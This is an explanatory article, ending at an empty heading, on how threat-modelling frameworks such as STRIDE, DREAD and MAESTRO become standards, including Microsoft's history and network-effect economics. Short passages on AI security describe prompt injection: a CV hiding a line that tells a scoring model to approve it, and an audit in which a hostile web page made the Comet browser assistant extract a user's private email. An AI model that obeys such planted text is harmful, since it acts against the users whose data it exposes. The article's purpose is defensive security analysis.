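# How threat-modelling frameworks such as STRIDE and MAESTRO become standards for AI security assessments

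## What is threat modelling, and what would it mean for one method to be the standard?

Threat modelling is the structured analysis of a system's design to find what could go wrong with its security and decide what to do about it. Engineers usually do it before or while they build, because a flaw in a design costs less to fix than one in running software. Practitioners and researchers have published many aids, including mnemonics, step-by-step processes, lists of known attacks and scoring formulas, and people call nearly all of them frameworks. The best known is STRIDE, a mnemonic created at Microsoft in 1999 for six kinds of threat. Since 2025, several newer frameworks, including MAESTRO, have competed for the same position in the security of language models and AI agents (software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools). Comparing them requires care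 with terms, because "threat", "framework" and "standard" each have several meanings in the field.

### Threats, vulnerabilities and attacks

In *The threats to our products*, the Microsoft memo that introduced STRIDE, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) distinguished three terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. A threat is any potential event, "malicious or otherwise", that could harm the system's resources. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes the event possible. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the vulnerability and cause the event. In one of their examples, the threat is that somebody poses as a bank customer and makes the bank process a debit from the customer's account again. The vulnerability is that the server does not check the sequence of the messages it receives. The attack is to record the customer's exchange with the server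 and send it again.

Kohnfelder and Garg wanted product teams to identify threats from the design, and only then look for vulnerabilities in the implementation. A team can therefore list threats before it writes any code. This is the main practical difference between threat modelling and penetration testing, in which testers attack a running system.

The vocabulary of threat modelling never settled, even at Microsoft. Adam Shostack was running the company's threat modelling programme when he wrote *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* in 2008. He observed that people used "threat" for both the attacker and the thing that might go wrong. "Threat model" also had two meanings, and could refer to a statement of which attackers a product must withstand or to the finished analysis of a design.

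### The diagram and the four questions

Before people can look for threats, they need a picture of the system, usually a data flow diagram. It has four kinds of element: external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores (files and databases) and the data flows between them. Microsoft's teams added the trust boundary, a dotted line or box where the two sides operate at different levels of privilege. The line now also marks where different parties control the two sides. According to Shostack, a typical Microsoft diagram had between 10 and 150 elements, and its complexity depended mostly on the number of trust boundaries and how much detail the team needed about what crossed them.

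The diagram is the team's answer to "What are we working on?", the first question in Shostack's Four Question Framework, which outlines threat modelling as a whole. The team then asks "What can go wrong?" and, for each problem it finds, "What are we going to do about it?" Once the work is finished, the team asks "Did we do a good job?"

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends the exact wording of the four questions. "Working on" keeps a team to the part it is changing now, whereas "building" can lead it to reopen the whole product. "What can go wrong?" avoids arguments over what counts as a threat. "Do about it" allows for accepting or transferring a risk as well as fixing it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by Shostack and fourteen other practitioners, changes the last question to "Did we do a good enough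 job?" Shostack grants that this suits beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long term.

The four questions don't prescribe a method for answering them. A team can answer the second using STRIDE, a list of known attacks or only its own experience, and the diagram is also optional. Shostack has written that the industry's consensus methods all rest on the four questions. He is an interested party, but his view has outside support. The energy company Equinor tells its developers in *Getting Started* that all threat modelling revolves around the four questions "regardless of methodology", and Amazon's cloud business uses them to organise its advice on generative AI.

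### What an AI security assessment is

NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *security assessment* in its glossary as testing or evaluating a system's security controls to see whether they are correctly in place, work as intended and produce the desired result. An AI security assessment does this for a system that contains an AI model. In practice it often includes a threat model, which testers use to decide where to look, and a round of deliberate attacks.

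The customer for a threat model is often the product's developer. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine its AI-powered browser, Comet, before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the firm divided the product into two trust zones, the user's own machine and Perplexity's servers, and traced how the assistant's tools moved data between them. The firm then tested those paths and showed that a hostile web page could extract a user's private email. Its account ends with five recommendations, the first of which is to map trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.

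Other assessments start inside a company. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* explains that Amazon's product teams must supply a threat model before the internal security review can begin. An organisation that deploys a model may also want to run its own tests, since it did not build the model but will be held responsible for it.

The deliverables vary. Trail of Bits advertises a written report giving the severity, difficulty and an exploit scenario for every finding. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the process that US federal agencies follow, has more bureaucratic outputs: an assessment plan, an assessment report, remedial work, and a "plan of action and milestones" for whatever remains. AWS's list is closer to what an engineer needs, with data flow diagrams, threat statements, numbered mitigations and test cases.

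### How AI systems differ from ordinary software

A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow it. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows text it received as data as if it were an instruction. Programmers learned to fix a similar weakness in database software by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has no such separation to enforce. David C thinks the weakness may never be fully fixed. A threat modeller can draw a trust boundary between the developer's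 instructions and a stranger's document, but nothing inside the model enforces it. Outputs also vary from run to run, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. If the model can call tools, the possible damage includes anything an attacker could do with direct access to them.

### Five kinds of framework

The word "framework" covers at least five kinds of aid, which do different jobs.

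| Kind | What it supplies | Examples | Question it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation method | Prompts for finding threats in one's own system | STRIDE; LINDDUN, its counterpart for privacy | What can go wrong? |
| Whole process | A sequence of steps from scope to decision | PASTA, in seven stages | All four |
| Threat catalogue | A ready-made list of known threats or attack techniques | OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications; MITRE ATLAS | What can go wrong? |
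| Risk-scoring scheme | Numbers for ranking what people have found | DREAD; CVSS | What are we going to do about it? |
| Layered architecture | A standard division of a system into parts to examine | MAESTRO, in seven layers | What are we working on? |

The kinds overlap, and one can contain another. *Threat Modeling* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), a survey from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, shows that PASTA uses data flow diagrams in its third stage, CVSS scores in its fifth and attack trees (diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps) in its sixth. The survey also lists CVSS as one of twelve "threat modeling methods", alongside STRIDE and PASTA, although CVSS rates the severity of vulnerabilities that somebody has already found and cannot be used to discover threats.

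Much criticism of frameworks rests on this mistake. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risk, criticises STRIDE-AI, an adaptation of STRIDE, for having no severity scores, and makes a similar complaint about ATLAS. Both observations are accurate, but a team that wants scores can add a scoring scheme. Shostack recalls that Microsoft added one, DREAD, early on because threat modelling "obviously" seemed to need risk ranking, but it produced numbers on scales that nobody had defined.

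A method's name is little help in telling which kind it is. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a later proposal with the same name as the one *CORTEX* criticises, is a six-phase assessment process assembled from ATLAS, the OWASP list and NIST's guidance on AI risk. In *TRACE*, Beyer (2026) sorts methods more carefully than most and states that MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attacker behaviour on which ATLAS is modelled, is not a method for the design stage. Beyer nevertheless grades ATT&CK and STRIDE on the same dimensions in a comparison table, where only Beyer's own method, TRACE, gets full marks throughout. Although the paper is about STRIDE's shortcomings, TRACE uses STRIDE to find threats.

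People who analyse actual systems tend to combine different kinds of framework. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026), a study of networked greenhouses and similar farms, uses STRIDE to list threats, ATT&CK to link them to known attacks on industrial equipment, an industrial security standard to organise the countermeasures, and DREAD to rank the results. AWS recommends using the OWASP list, ATLAS and STRIDE together to help answer the second question. However, the frameworks' categories do not always correspond. *ISADM* (2025), which combines STRIDE with ATT&CK and a catalogue of defences called D3FEND, acknowledges that the three have "different ontologies" and leaves the analyst to pick the closest match when there is no exact one.

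Frameworks of the same kind do compete, such as two mnemonics for finding threats in an AI agent or two ways of dividing an agent into layers. Frameworks of different kinds can also compete for people's attention. In 2008 Shostack estimated that most people doing threat modelling at Microsoft had received at most two hours of training in the previous few years. That is enough time to learn one framework, and the one taught has an advantage regardless of its merits.

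### De facto, formal and legal standards

A de facto standard is a method that people treat as the normal choice although no authority has imposed it. People who call STRIDE "the standard" usually mean it in this sense. The evidence that a method has become a de facto standard is in what textbooks teach, what tools support and what reviewers expect to see.

A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has adopted. The clearest example in AI security is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted on 8 December 2025. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports that national standards organisations approved it by vote. They had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting national standard.

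Formal status does not give a document the force of law. In its catalogue entry for *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body, EVS, lists "None" under the directives or regulations behind the standard. The text derives from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code in which "shall" marks a requirement. A company can disregard the requirements in such a document until a statute, a regulator or a customer's contract makes them binding.

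A rule can also require threat modelling without requiring a particular method, so threat modelling could become compulsory for every AI system without any framework becoming the standard. ETSI obliges developers and operators to analyse threats and recommends that their threat modelling cover attacks specific to AI, such as the poisoning of training data, but it does not specify a method in any of its provisions. It lists ATLAS and an OWASP guide only as informative references, which nobody has to follow to conform. According to the Software Engineering Institute's *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (2018), threat modelling was also mandatory at the US Defense Department, where people used various methods, some of them plain checklists.

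### Mentioned, used, required

Claims that a framework has "wide adoption" tend to merge three levels that need separate evidence.

At the lowest level, a framework is only mentioned. Citations, blog posts, conference talks and vendors' pages are evidence of this, and they are plentiful because mentioning a framework takes almost no effort. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a tool for tracking threats to the protocol that connects language models to outside tools. It discusses MAESTRO in one sentence on related work, which calls the framework's seven layers useful. The tool sorts threats by STRIDE category and does not use MAESTRO, but a citation count would credit both frameworks equally.

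A framework is in use when people have applied it to real systems. Surveys of practitioners, case studies and published assessments can show this, though each has weaknesses. Survey answers depend on who replies and on what they understand by "use". Case studies often come from a framework's inventors. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), for example, describes one in which the framework's mitigation phase cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to 15%. This is some evidence that the mitigations helped, but not that anyone else has adopted the framework. The Comet audit is better evidence of use, because it was done for a paying client with a product to ship. Trail of Bits used its own process, TRAIL, and Perplexity's security lead said afterwards that it now informs the company's continuing tests.

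A framework is required when a contract, rule or employer demands it by name. Such demands may appear in tender documents, regulations, internal policies and job advertisements. An advertisement that asks for "threat modelling experience" is evidence of demand for the practice but not for any particular framework, so only one that names STRIDE counts as evidence for STRIDE. Kohnfelder and Garg wrote that all Microsoft products "should" use STRIDE, but this was the recommendation of an internal task force, which is slightly weaker than a requirement. AWS requires its teams to produce a threat model, but its published advice presents STRIDE as something a team can use if it helps.

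## How did STRIDE become the default method for software?

Kohnfelder and Garg published their memo on 1 April 1999 in *Interface*, a journal for Microsoft's own staff. They described six kinds of threat, explaining what each one was, what its instances had in common, how it might appear in practice and which products it could affect. The memo contains no step-by-step process or data flow diagram. In *20 Years of STRIDE*, an article on the website of his firm, Shostack + Associates, Shostack calls the memo "revolutionary" because it was the first to structure the search for threats. He contrasts it with a paper on smart cards that he and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote at about the same time. That paper gave readers the results of two experts thinking hard about a problem, but little help in doing the same for their own products.

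In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg applied STRIDE to whole products. They reasoned, for example, that elevation of privilege did not apply to desktop applications, because these rely on the operating system to tell privileged users from ordinary ones. They also listed problems that software alone could not solve, such as a rogue administrator or a trusted supplier whose program sends users' details back to the supplier without asking. Microsoft's staff later began applying the categories to the parts of a diagram, which made STRIDE much easier to use.

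### The six categories

Each STRIDE category is the violation of a property that a secure system should have. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006) matched each category to its property in *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, an article for Microsoft's developer magazine.

| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Posing as another person or system | A web page imitates a log-on screen and collects passwords |
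| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission | An attacker alters a packet as it crosses the network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A customer denies having placed an order |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people who should not see it | An employee reads a colleague's payroll data in transit |
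| Denial of service | Availability | Making a system unusable or slow | An attacker fills a database so that it stops accepting requests |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining abilities that one should not have | An ordinary user runs commands as an administrator |

The pairing helps people who are not security specialists, because they can work out the defence from the property. Authentication protects against spoofing, encryption against disclosure, and digital signatures and secure logs against repudiation. Larry Osterman, a developer who worked on Windows audio, explained in Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* (2007) that each category has its own set of mitigations, so a team that has classified a threat should know how to deal with it.

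Osterman conceded that the categories overlap heavily. Microsoft's David LeBlanc, who had helped to popularise STRIDE, wrote in an August 2007 blog post that an attacker who elevates their privileges may then be able to do everything else on the list, so one event can fall under all six headings. He admitted that nobody had developed STRIDE with "any real academic rigor", but thought it useful for focusing a discussion on what to do about a specific problem. Overlap matters less in a set of prompts than in a scientific classification. If two prompts lead a team to the same threat, the team has wasted a few minutes, and Hernan, Lambert and colleagues welcomed "a little redundancy".

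### How outsiders learned about STRIDE

People outside Microsoft could read about STRIDE in books and magazines long before they could read the memo. Michael Howard and David LeBlanc published *Writing Secure Code* through Microsoft's own press in 2001. Jon Udell's blog post *Threat modeling* (2004) notes that threat modelling grew from a section of one chapter in the first edition to its own chapter in the second, which appeared in 2002. The book was also mandatory reading at Microsoft, according to *Michael Howard*, a short profile in CODE Magazine.

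Howard (2002) explained all six categories in *Threat Modeling*, an article for the same magazine's November/December issue, so STRIDE was public by the end of 2002. He presented it as one part of a seven-step process. A team of at most ten people broke the application into components, asked the six STRIDE questions about each one, and drew a threat tree for each threat to show what an attacker would have to do. The team then ranked the threats and decided how to respond. Howard reported that Microsoft's teams found about half of the bugs through threat analysis and the rest through testing and code review. He gave no data for this estimate and was one of the method's main promoters.

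Microsoft did not release the memo until 2009. Wikipedia's *STRIDE (security)* dates Shostack's blog post about it to 27 August of that year, and the surviving copy has a 2009 copyright line. By then even Microsoft's specialists no longer knew exactly where STRIDE came from. In slides for a conference talk, Shostack (2008) got the memo's title wrong and omitted Kohnfelder as an author. An early version of his *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* also omitted Kohnfelder, which he later corrected. Shostack headed the company's threat modelling programme, so if he did not know who had written the memo, it probably had little to do with STRIDE's spread after the first few years, and the books mattered more.

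### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft's managers made threat modelling compulsory. In February and March 2002 the Windows teams held a "security push", a concentrated period of training, threat modelling, code review and testing. By the end of the year, according to Howard, the company would not sign off a product's design without a threat model. In 2004 it formally introduced the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which drew on the lessons of the 2002 push and later ones and set security tasks for every phase of a product's development.

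*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) described the SDL to outsiders. A central security team assigned an adviser to each product. The product team modelled threats during design, scanned and reviewed its code, and had to undergo a Final Security Review before release. The SDL was becoming mandatory for any software that would handle personal data, run in an organisation or connect to a network. Little was exempt except stand-alone programs such as games for young children.

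The central team considered threat modelling the most important part of the SDL, though Lipner and Howard acknowledged that this was based on opinion and anecdote. They had better evidence for the SDL as a whole. For instance, Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for a new version of its web server in the two years after its release. Lipner and Howard still thought it premature to draw firm conclusions, and bulletin counts cannot separate the effect of threat modelling from that of code review or testing.

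Lipner and Howard required teams to use "a structured methodology" for threat modelling, and the one they outlined began with the assets that the software had to protect. The SDL therefore made threat modelling compulsory, but Lipner and Howard never mentioned STRIDE. STRIDE benefited anyway because Microsoft's engineers learned threat modelling from books and training that included it.

### Too many steps

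Making threat modelling mandatory did not make the threat models good. Shostack joined Microsoft on 5 June 2006. In Shostack + Associates' *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling*, he recalls that Eric Bidstrup, one of his managers, told him on his first day that threat modelling wasn't working and that he should fix it. The sessions went well when an expert such as Howard or LeBlanc was in the room, but sometimes went wrong without one. The Windows division alone had 6,000 engineers, and there was no automated way to review their threat models.

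Shostack (2007), in *The Trouble with Threat Modeling*, blamed the processes in Microsoft's own books. There were too many for a novice to choose between. In his 2008 slides he listed nine in use around the company, two of them specific to particular teams, and estimated that staff had invented more than one a year. The process in the SDL book of 2006 had nine steps and others had as many as eleven. (Shostack's retrospective, written twenty years later, puts the number at roughly 17, but his accounts from the time are probably more reliable.)

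Some steps made sense only to experts. In several processes, teams first had to list their assets, and Shostack gave the example of GDI, the Windows graphics library. A security specialist might be able to name the library's assets, but other engineers would get stuck and not know whether they could skip the step. Jargon such as "repudiation" also gave engineers the impression that the process was for experts and that nobody expected them to do it well. Teams also did not know how much detail a diagram needed or how many threats to find before stopping.

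The cost attracted criticism too. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling the Bold Button is Boring* (2007), LeBlanc estimated that one threat model for an Office feature had cost the company $1,600 and found no threats. One person had spent two hours writing it and six people had each spent an hour reviewing it, at an hourly rate of $200 that LeBlanc admitted to making up. He thought colleagues from the Windows division were generalising from their own product. Almost every correct threat model in Windows included a trust boundary, whereas many in Office had none.

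STRIDE survived these complaints because it did not depend on any one process. Howard used it in his seven steps. Frank Swiderski and Window Snyder used it to classify threats in their 2004 book, *Threat Modeling*, according to a review on Microsoft's developer blogs (Microsoft, 2005). When Shostack and his colleagues replaced the longer processes with a four-step one, they kept the six categories but changed how people applied them.

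### STRIDE per element

The new method, STRIDE per element, first appeared in full in the 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues. Its four steps are to draw the system, list the threats, decide on mitigations and check the result.

The team begins with a data flow diagram and checks that it makes sense. Every data store needs somebody who reads it, and data cannot move between a person and a disk without a process in between. The team can merge similar elements inside the same trust boundary to keep the diagram small. It then goes through the elements one by one, considering only the threats that usually affect each type.

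| Element | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Yes | | Yes | | | | 2 |
| Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Data store | | Yes | Logs only | Yes | Yes | | 3 (4 for a log) |
| Data flow | | Yes | | Yes | Yes | | 3 |

Logs get an extra prompt because an attacker who deletes the record of an action can then deny having taken it. Howard had explained some of the empty cells in 2002, when he published an earlier table relating diagram elements to STRIDE. A user's details leak from a data store or another part of the system, so the disclosure threat belongs there. To deny service to a user, an attacker must attack a process, data store or data flow that the user relies on. Elevation of privilege is possible only through a process that grants or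 uses higher privileges.

According to Shostack, the method derives from Shawn Hernan and Howard's analysis of flaws from CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and from the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. The analysis was unpublished, so outsiders could not check how well the table fitted the cases. It also reflected one company's experience, since it concentrated on problems for which Microsoft issued updates. Shostack did not claim that the table applied universally, and he expected other organisations to extend or replace it. An organisation concerned about privacy, for example, might add information disclosure to the row for external entities.

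The table also gives a simple counting rule. Suppose a diagram has *E* external entities, *P* processes, *S* data stores and *F* data flows, and *L* of the data stores hold logs. The number of prompts is:

2*E* + 6*P* + 3*S* + *L* + 3*F*

Hernan, Lambert and colleagues used the example of a system that collects sales figures from a company's sales staff. In their first diagram, the server side had two processes, two data stores and three data flows. That made 27 prompts: 12 for the processes, 6 for the data stores and 9 for the data flows. They then merged the two processes into one, which removed six prompts.

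A typical Microsoft diagram has 10 to 150 elements. If a fifth are external entities, a fifth are processes, a tenth are data stores without logs and half are data flows, the smallest diagram produces 34 prompts and the largest 510. At five minutes per prompt, the small diagram takes just under three hours and the large one more than 42. In his slides, Shostack set a lower minimum of applying STRIDE to each element that touches a trust boundary. A fixed list of prompts also addressed one of the complaints about the older processes, because a team knew it could stop once it had worked through the list.

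The sales system also shows the method's limits. For the data flow from the sales staff to the server, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues asked whether somebody could change the figures on the way, read them, or block them on the last day of the quarter. These sensible questions did not lead them to one easy attack, in which a salesperson submits the same sales twice to win a trip to Hawaii. They found it only when they turned to the threat trees in the SDL book, which include a check for whether time stamps or counters protect a data flow against replayed messages. STRIDE had led them to consider tampering with that data flow, but they needed the more detailed list to find the attack. Kohnfelder and Garg had used a similar attack, the replayed bank debit, as an example of spoofing. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues advised readers not to get "too hung up over the terminology".

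They reported that Microsoft's teams had found a design problem nearly every time they used the method, but gave no figures and did not compare it with any other method.

### A method for non-experts

In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack treated adoption as a design problem. The intended user was an engineer with "a modicum of security expertise" and probably no more than two hours of recent training. Microsoft had earlier advised engineers to "think like an attacker", but this meant nothing to many of them, and they were reluctant to admit it. Shostack compared it to asking security experts to think like professional chefs.

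He judged each step of a process by what it required of such a user. Most engineers can describe how people will use their product. Determining the types of threat it faces, a step in the older processes, was "almost certainly out of the reach of non-experts" and likely to start arguments among experts. With STRIDE per element, engineers can look up the types of threat in a table.

Shostack also wanted the results of threat modelling to fit into work that engineers already did. In 2007 he had noted that a threat is not quite a bug, since a team can mitigate a threat but never remove it, and that threats therefore went untracked. By 2008 he advised filing threats as bugs and mitigations as features anyway, because developers understand both and organisations know how to manage them. He also encouraged staff to open discussions about security by asking "can I see your threat model?", which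 put pressure on teams to have a good one.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper asked for evidence that Microsoft's approaches were the right ones. Shostack replied that he was claiming only that they were useful for the problems he had described. He accepted the method's weak theoretical foundations as a trade-off for its simplicity. Academic researchers later tested how accurately people find threats with STRIDE, but by then it was well established. In 2008, Shostack already considered data flow diagrams "strongly entrenched" at Microsoft and wanted any proposed replacement to show a clear benefit.

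### Why DREAD failed

DREAD, a formula for scoring the risk of each threat, began with many of STRIDE's advantages. It came from the same company, had a memorable name and appeared in the second edition of *Writing Secure Code*. LeBlanc traced it to a security push by the Visual Studio team, shortly before the one for Windows. The University of Wisconsin's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), a course text, credits it to Jason Taylor of the Internet Explorer team.

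A team using DREAD rates a threat from 1 to 10 on five factors: damage, reproducibility (how reliably the attack works), exploitability (how easy it is to launch), affected users and discoverability. The score is the average:

DREAD = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) / 5

LeBlanc showed the problem with two extreme cases. A well-known nuisance such as a pop-up window might get 1 for damage and 10 for everything else. A catastrophic flaw that is very hard to discover would get 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else, so both would score 8.2. He proposed a fix that used only high, medium and low ratings and gave damage the most weight, but said that Microsoft was not using it much. At the time, the Office group still used the original formula, and some other groups had changed the weights.

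In *The DREAD Pirates*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack explains that people using DREAD gave different scores because there was no agreed difference between a 6 and a 7. If a team had decided to fix everything above 6.5, that difference could determine whether it fixed a flaw at all. Publishing the details of an obscure flaw could also raise its discoverability from 1 to 10 overnight, adding 1.8 to the overall score. A flaw that the team had left alone at 5.5 would then score 7.3, above the threshold. Microsoft had a separate system for rating flaws that outsiders reported, and its ratings repeatedly conflicted with DREAD's. The company eventually replaced DREAD with a "bug bar", a set of criteria for deciding how serious a bug is.

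LeBlanc was right that both methods lacked rigour, but a scoring error can do more harm than a classification error. An engineer who files a replay attack under the wrong STRIDE category has still recorded it, but one who scores it 6 when it should be 7 may leave it in the product.

Outside Microsoft, DREAD never entirely disappeared. Students at Wisconsin still learn it, and the 2026 study of networked greenhouses used it to rank threats. Shostack thinks the name has helped keep it in use.

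### Free tools, a card game and a textbook

Microsoft also gave outsiders software for threat modelling. Swiderski had released a free tool by May 2004, but the SDL Threat Modeling Tool of November 2008 was more ambitious. Shostack, who had worked on it for 18 months, wrote in his blog post *SDL Announcements* (2008) that it put much of the thinking in his paper into a form any software engineer could use. Steve Lipner said in a Microsoft interview, *Sharing Security for Developers Industrywide* (2008), that the tool would give feedback on diagrams, guide the user through the analysis and connect to bug-tracking systems. The download was free, but slides from a talk hosted by OWASP, a software security non-profit, show that the tool required Visio 2007, Microsoft's commercial drawing program. Microsoft (2010) said it shared its tools because it believed that more secure code benefits the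 whole industry.

The University of Wisconsin's chapter on Microsoft's method calls the development of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool "a key enabler" in promoting the method. The tool used STRIDE, so engineers who adopted the tool learned STRIDE whether or not they had compared it with other methods.

Elevation of Privilege, a card game named after STRIDE's sixth category, was aimed at developers who found threat modelling difficult or dull. In *On Threat Modeling* (Shostack + Friends Blog, February 2012), Shostack told readers, with some irony, that their threat modelling was failing because they weren't using the game. The cards form an appendix to Shostack's textbook *Threat Modeling* (2014), whose chapter on STRIDE credits Kohnfelder and Garg and describes the mnemonic as a way to help developers identify the attacks that software tends to experience.

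Outsiders thus received the method in pieces over more than a decade.

| Part | First use or date at Microsoft | Available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The six categories | April 1999 | By late 2002, in print |
| The memo itself | April 1999 | August 2009 |
| DREAD | Around the start of 2002 | 2002, in *Writing Secure Code* |
| Security Development Lifecycle | Formal introduction in 2004 | Conference paper in December 2004; book in 2006 |
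| STRIDE per element | By 2006 | Early table in 2002; full method in November 2006 |
| SDL Threat Modeling Tool | In development from about 2007 | November 2008 |
| Elevation of Privilege | Not known | By February 2012 |
| Shostack's textbook | Not a Microsoft publication | February 2014 |

There is less evidence about how many companies outside Microsoft adopted STRIDE in these years. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012), an employee who had spent a year helping customers adopt SDL practices ranks threat modelling among the most valuable, so at least some customers were being taught threat modelling. The academic record is clearer. *Threat modeling: from infancy to maturity* (2020), by researchers including Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen, credits STRIDE with starting systematic threat modelling and reports that such processes have gained ground in universities and industry.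 Shostack cites a count by Hyunsuk Cho and Seungjoo Kim, who found 273 academic papers on threat modelling from 2023 alone, compared with 261 from 2003 to 2016. The count covers the whole field, most of which developed after STRIDE was already in textbooks.

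## Why do some security methods become the reference and others fade?

STRIDE and DREAD started with many of the same advantages, but Microsoft kept STRIDE and dropped DREAD, partly because DREAD's scores were inconsistent. Inconsistent methods can still become references, however, and some of the best-known references in security have faults that their own maintainers admit. Economists and sociologists have studied how standards win in other fields, such as typewriters and cancer treatment, and their explanations lead to different predictions about security methods.

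### How an early lead becomes permanent

The classic example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why the QWERTY layout outlived the reason for it. Christopher Sholes had arranged the keys that way to stop the typebars from jamming. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs without typebars did not jam, and some came with an "Ideal" layout whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rivals began offering QWERTY as an option.

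David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the beginning. A typewriter was worth more to an employer if typists already knew its keys (David calls this technical interrelatedness). Every QWERTY machine sold gave typists another reason to learn QWERTY, which made the next QWERTY machine easier to sell. Makers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so makers adopted the layout typists knew. According to David, US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on a faster layout would pay for itself within ten days, but ordinary employers had little reason to pay for a skill that a typist could take to another firm.

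Railways have a similar history. New lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when engineers favoured a different one, according to an encyclopaedia entry on *path dependence*. Klein (2007) notes in *Paul David on Path Dependence* that critics have seriously contested the facts of David's examples, including the QWERTY keyboard. QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that an inferior standard can win, although the mechanism could still operate wherever David's conditions hold.

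Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed mathematically that lock-in does not require anyone to choose badly. In his model, two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For somebody who prefers A:

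value of A = *a* + *r* × (number who have chosen A)

value of B = *b* + *r* × (number who have chosen B)

Here *a* is larger than *b*, and *r* is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. This person will choose B anyway once B's lead exceeds (*a* − *b*) / *r*. People who prefer B have a similar threshold in the other direction. Once the lead passes either threshold, everybody chooses the leader and the lead can only grow. Until then, the lead depends on who happens to arrive first.

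Suppose personal preference is worth as much as four and a half earlier adopters in both groups. A lead of five then settles the contest. If A and B start even, each wins half the time, after 25 adoptions on average. If a company already uses A in three of its teams, A wins 80% of the time, although nobody's preferences have changed. If *r* is negative, meaning popularity makes a technology less attractive, the two share the market and early chance events average out. Arthur assumed that both technologies were open to all and that nobody manipulated the contest. Later models added a sponsor who pays for promotion, in which case a sponsored technology can beat a better one.

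### How much do other users matter to a security method?

The size of *r* depends on why other users matter. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish three sources of benefit. A telephone is directly more useful when more people have one. A popular computer attracts more software, which is an indirect benefit. A popular car is easier to get repaired, and foreign manufacturers' sales suffered at first because buyers knew these companies had thin service networks. In a footnote, they add subtler effects: information about popular brands is easier to find, buyers treat market share as a sign of quality, and some people buy what others buy.

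An elicitation method such as STRIDE has almost no direct network effect, because two companies can use different methods for years without either noticing. Popularity still helps in weaker ways, since a popular method has more tools, courses and experienced colleagues. Shostack was once surprised to find that an entire security team at Microsoft was fluent in threat modelling although none of them had taken a class. They had learned it from other people, which is harder with an obscure method. A severity score or a numbered attack technique has a stronger direct network effect, because it is useful only if the recipient knows what it means.

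The need to retrain is also a weaker reason to stay with STRIDE than it was for typists to stay with QWERTY. If most practitioners have had two hours of training, they would need only about two hours to learn a replacement. Replacing tools, templates, old threat models and reviewers' habits would probably take more work.

Expectations can determine which product dominates before any product has many users. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay the product's basic value to them plus an amount that rises with the expected size of its network. If customers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. People spend time learning a free framework rather than money buying it, but the same reasoning applies. Its promoters therefore have a reason to announce "wide adoption" early, because people who believe the announcement may adopt the framework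 and make it true.

Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it. For security frameworks, the closest equivalent to compatibility is a crosswalk, a table that maps one framework's categories to another's. A new framework's developers have more to gain from publishing one than an established framework's owners do, because it lets people try the new framework without giving up the old.

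*Adoption of Information Technology Under Network Effects* examines competition between vendors and finds that a de facto standard emerges if users care more about compatibility than about how well a product suits them, and that the market splits if they care more about suitability. By this reasoning, security should have one main severity score but could support several elicitation methods, each suited to a different kind of system.

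### Why people try a method in the first place

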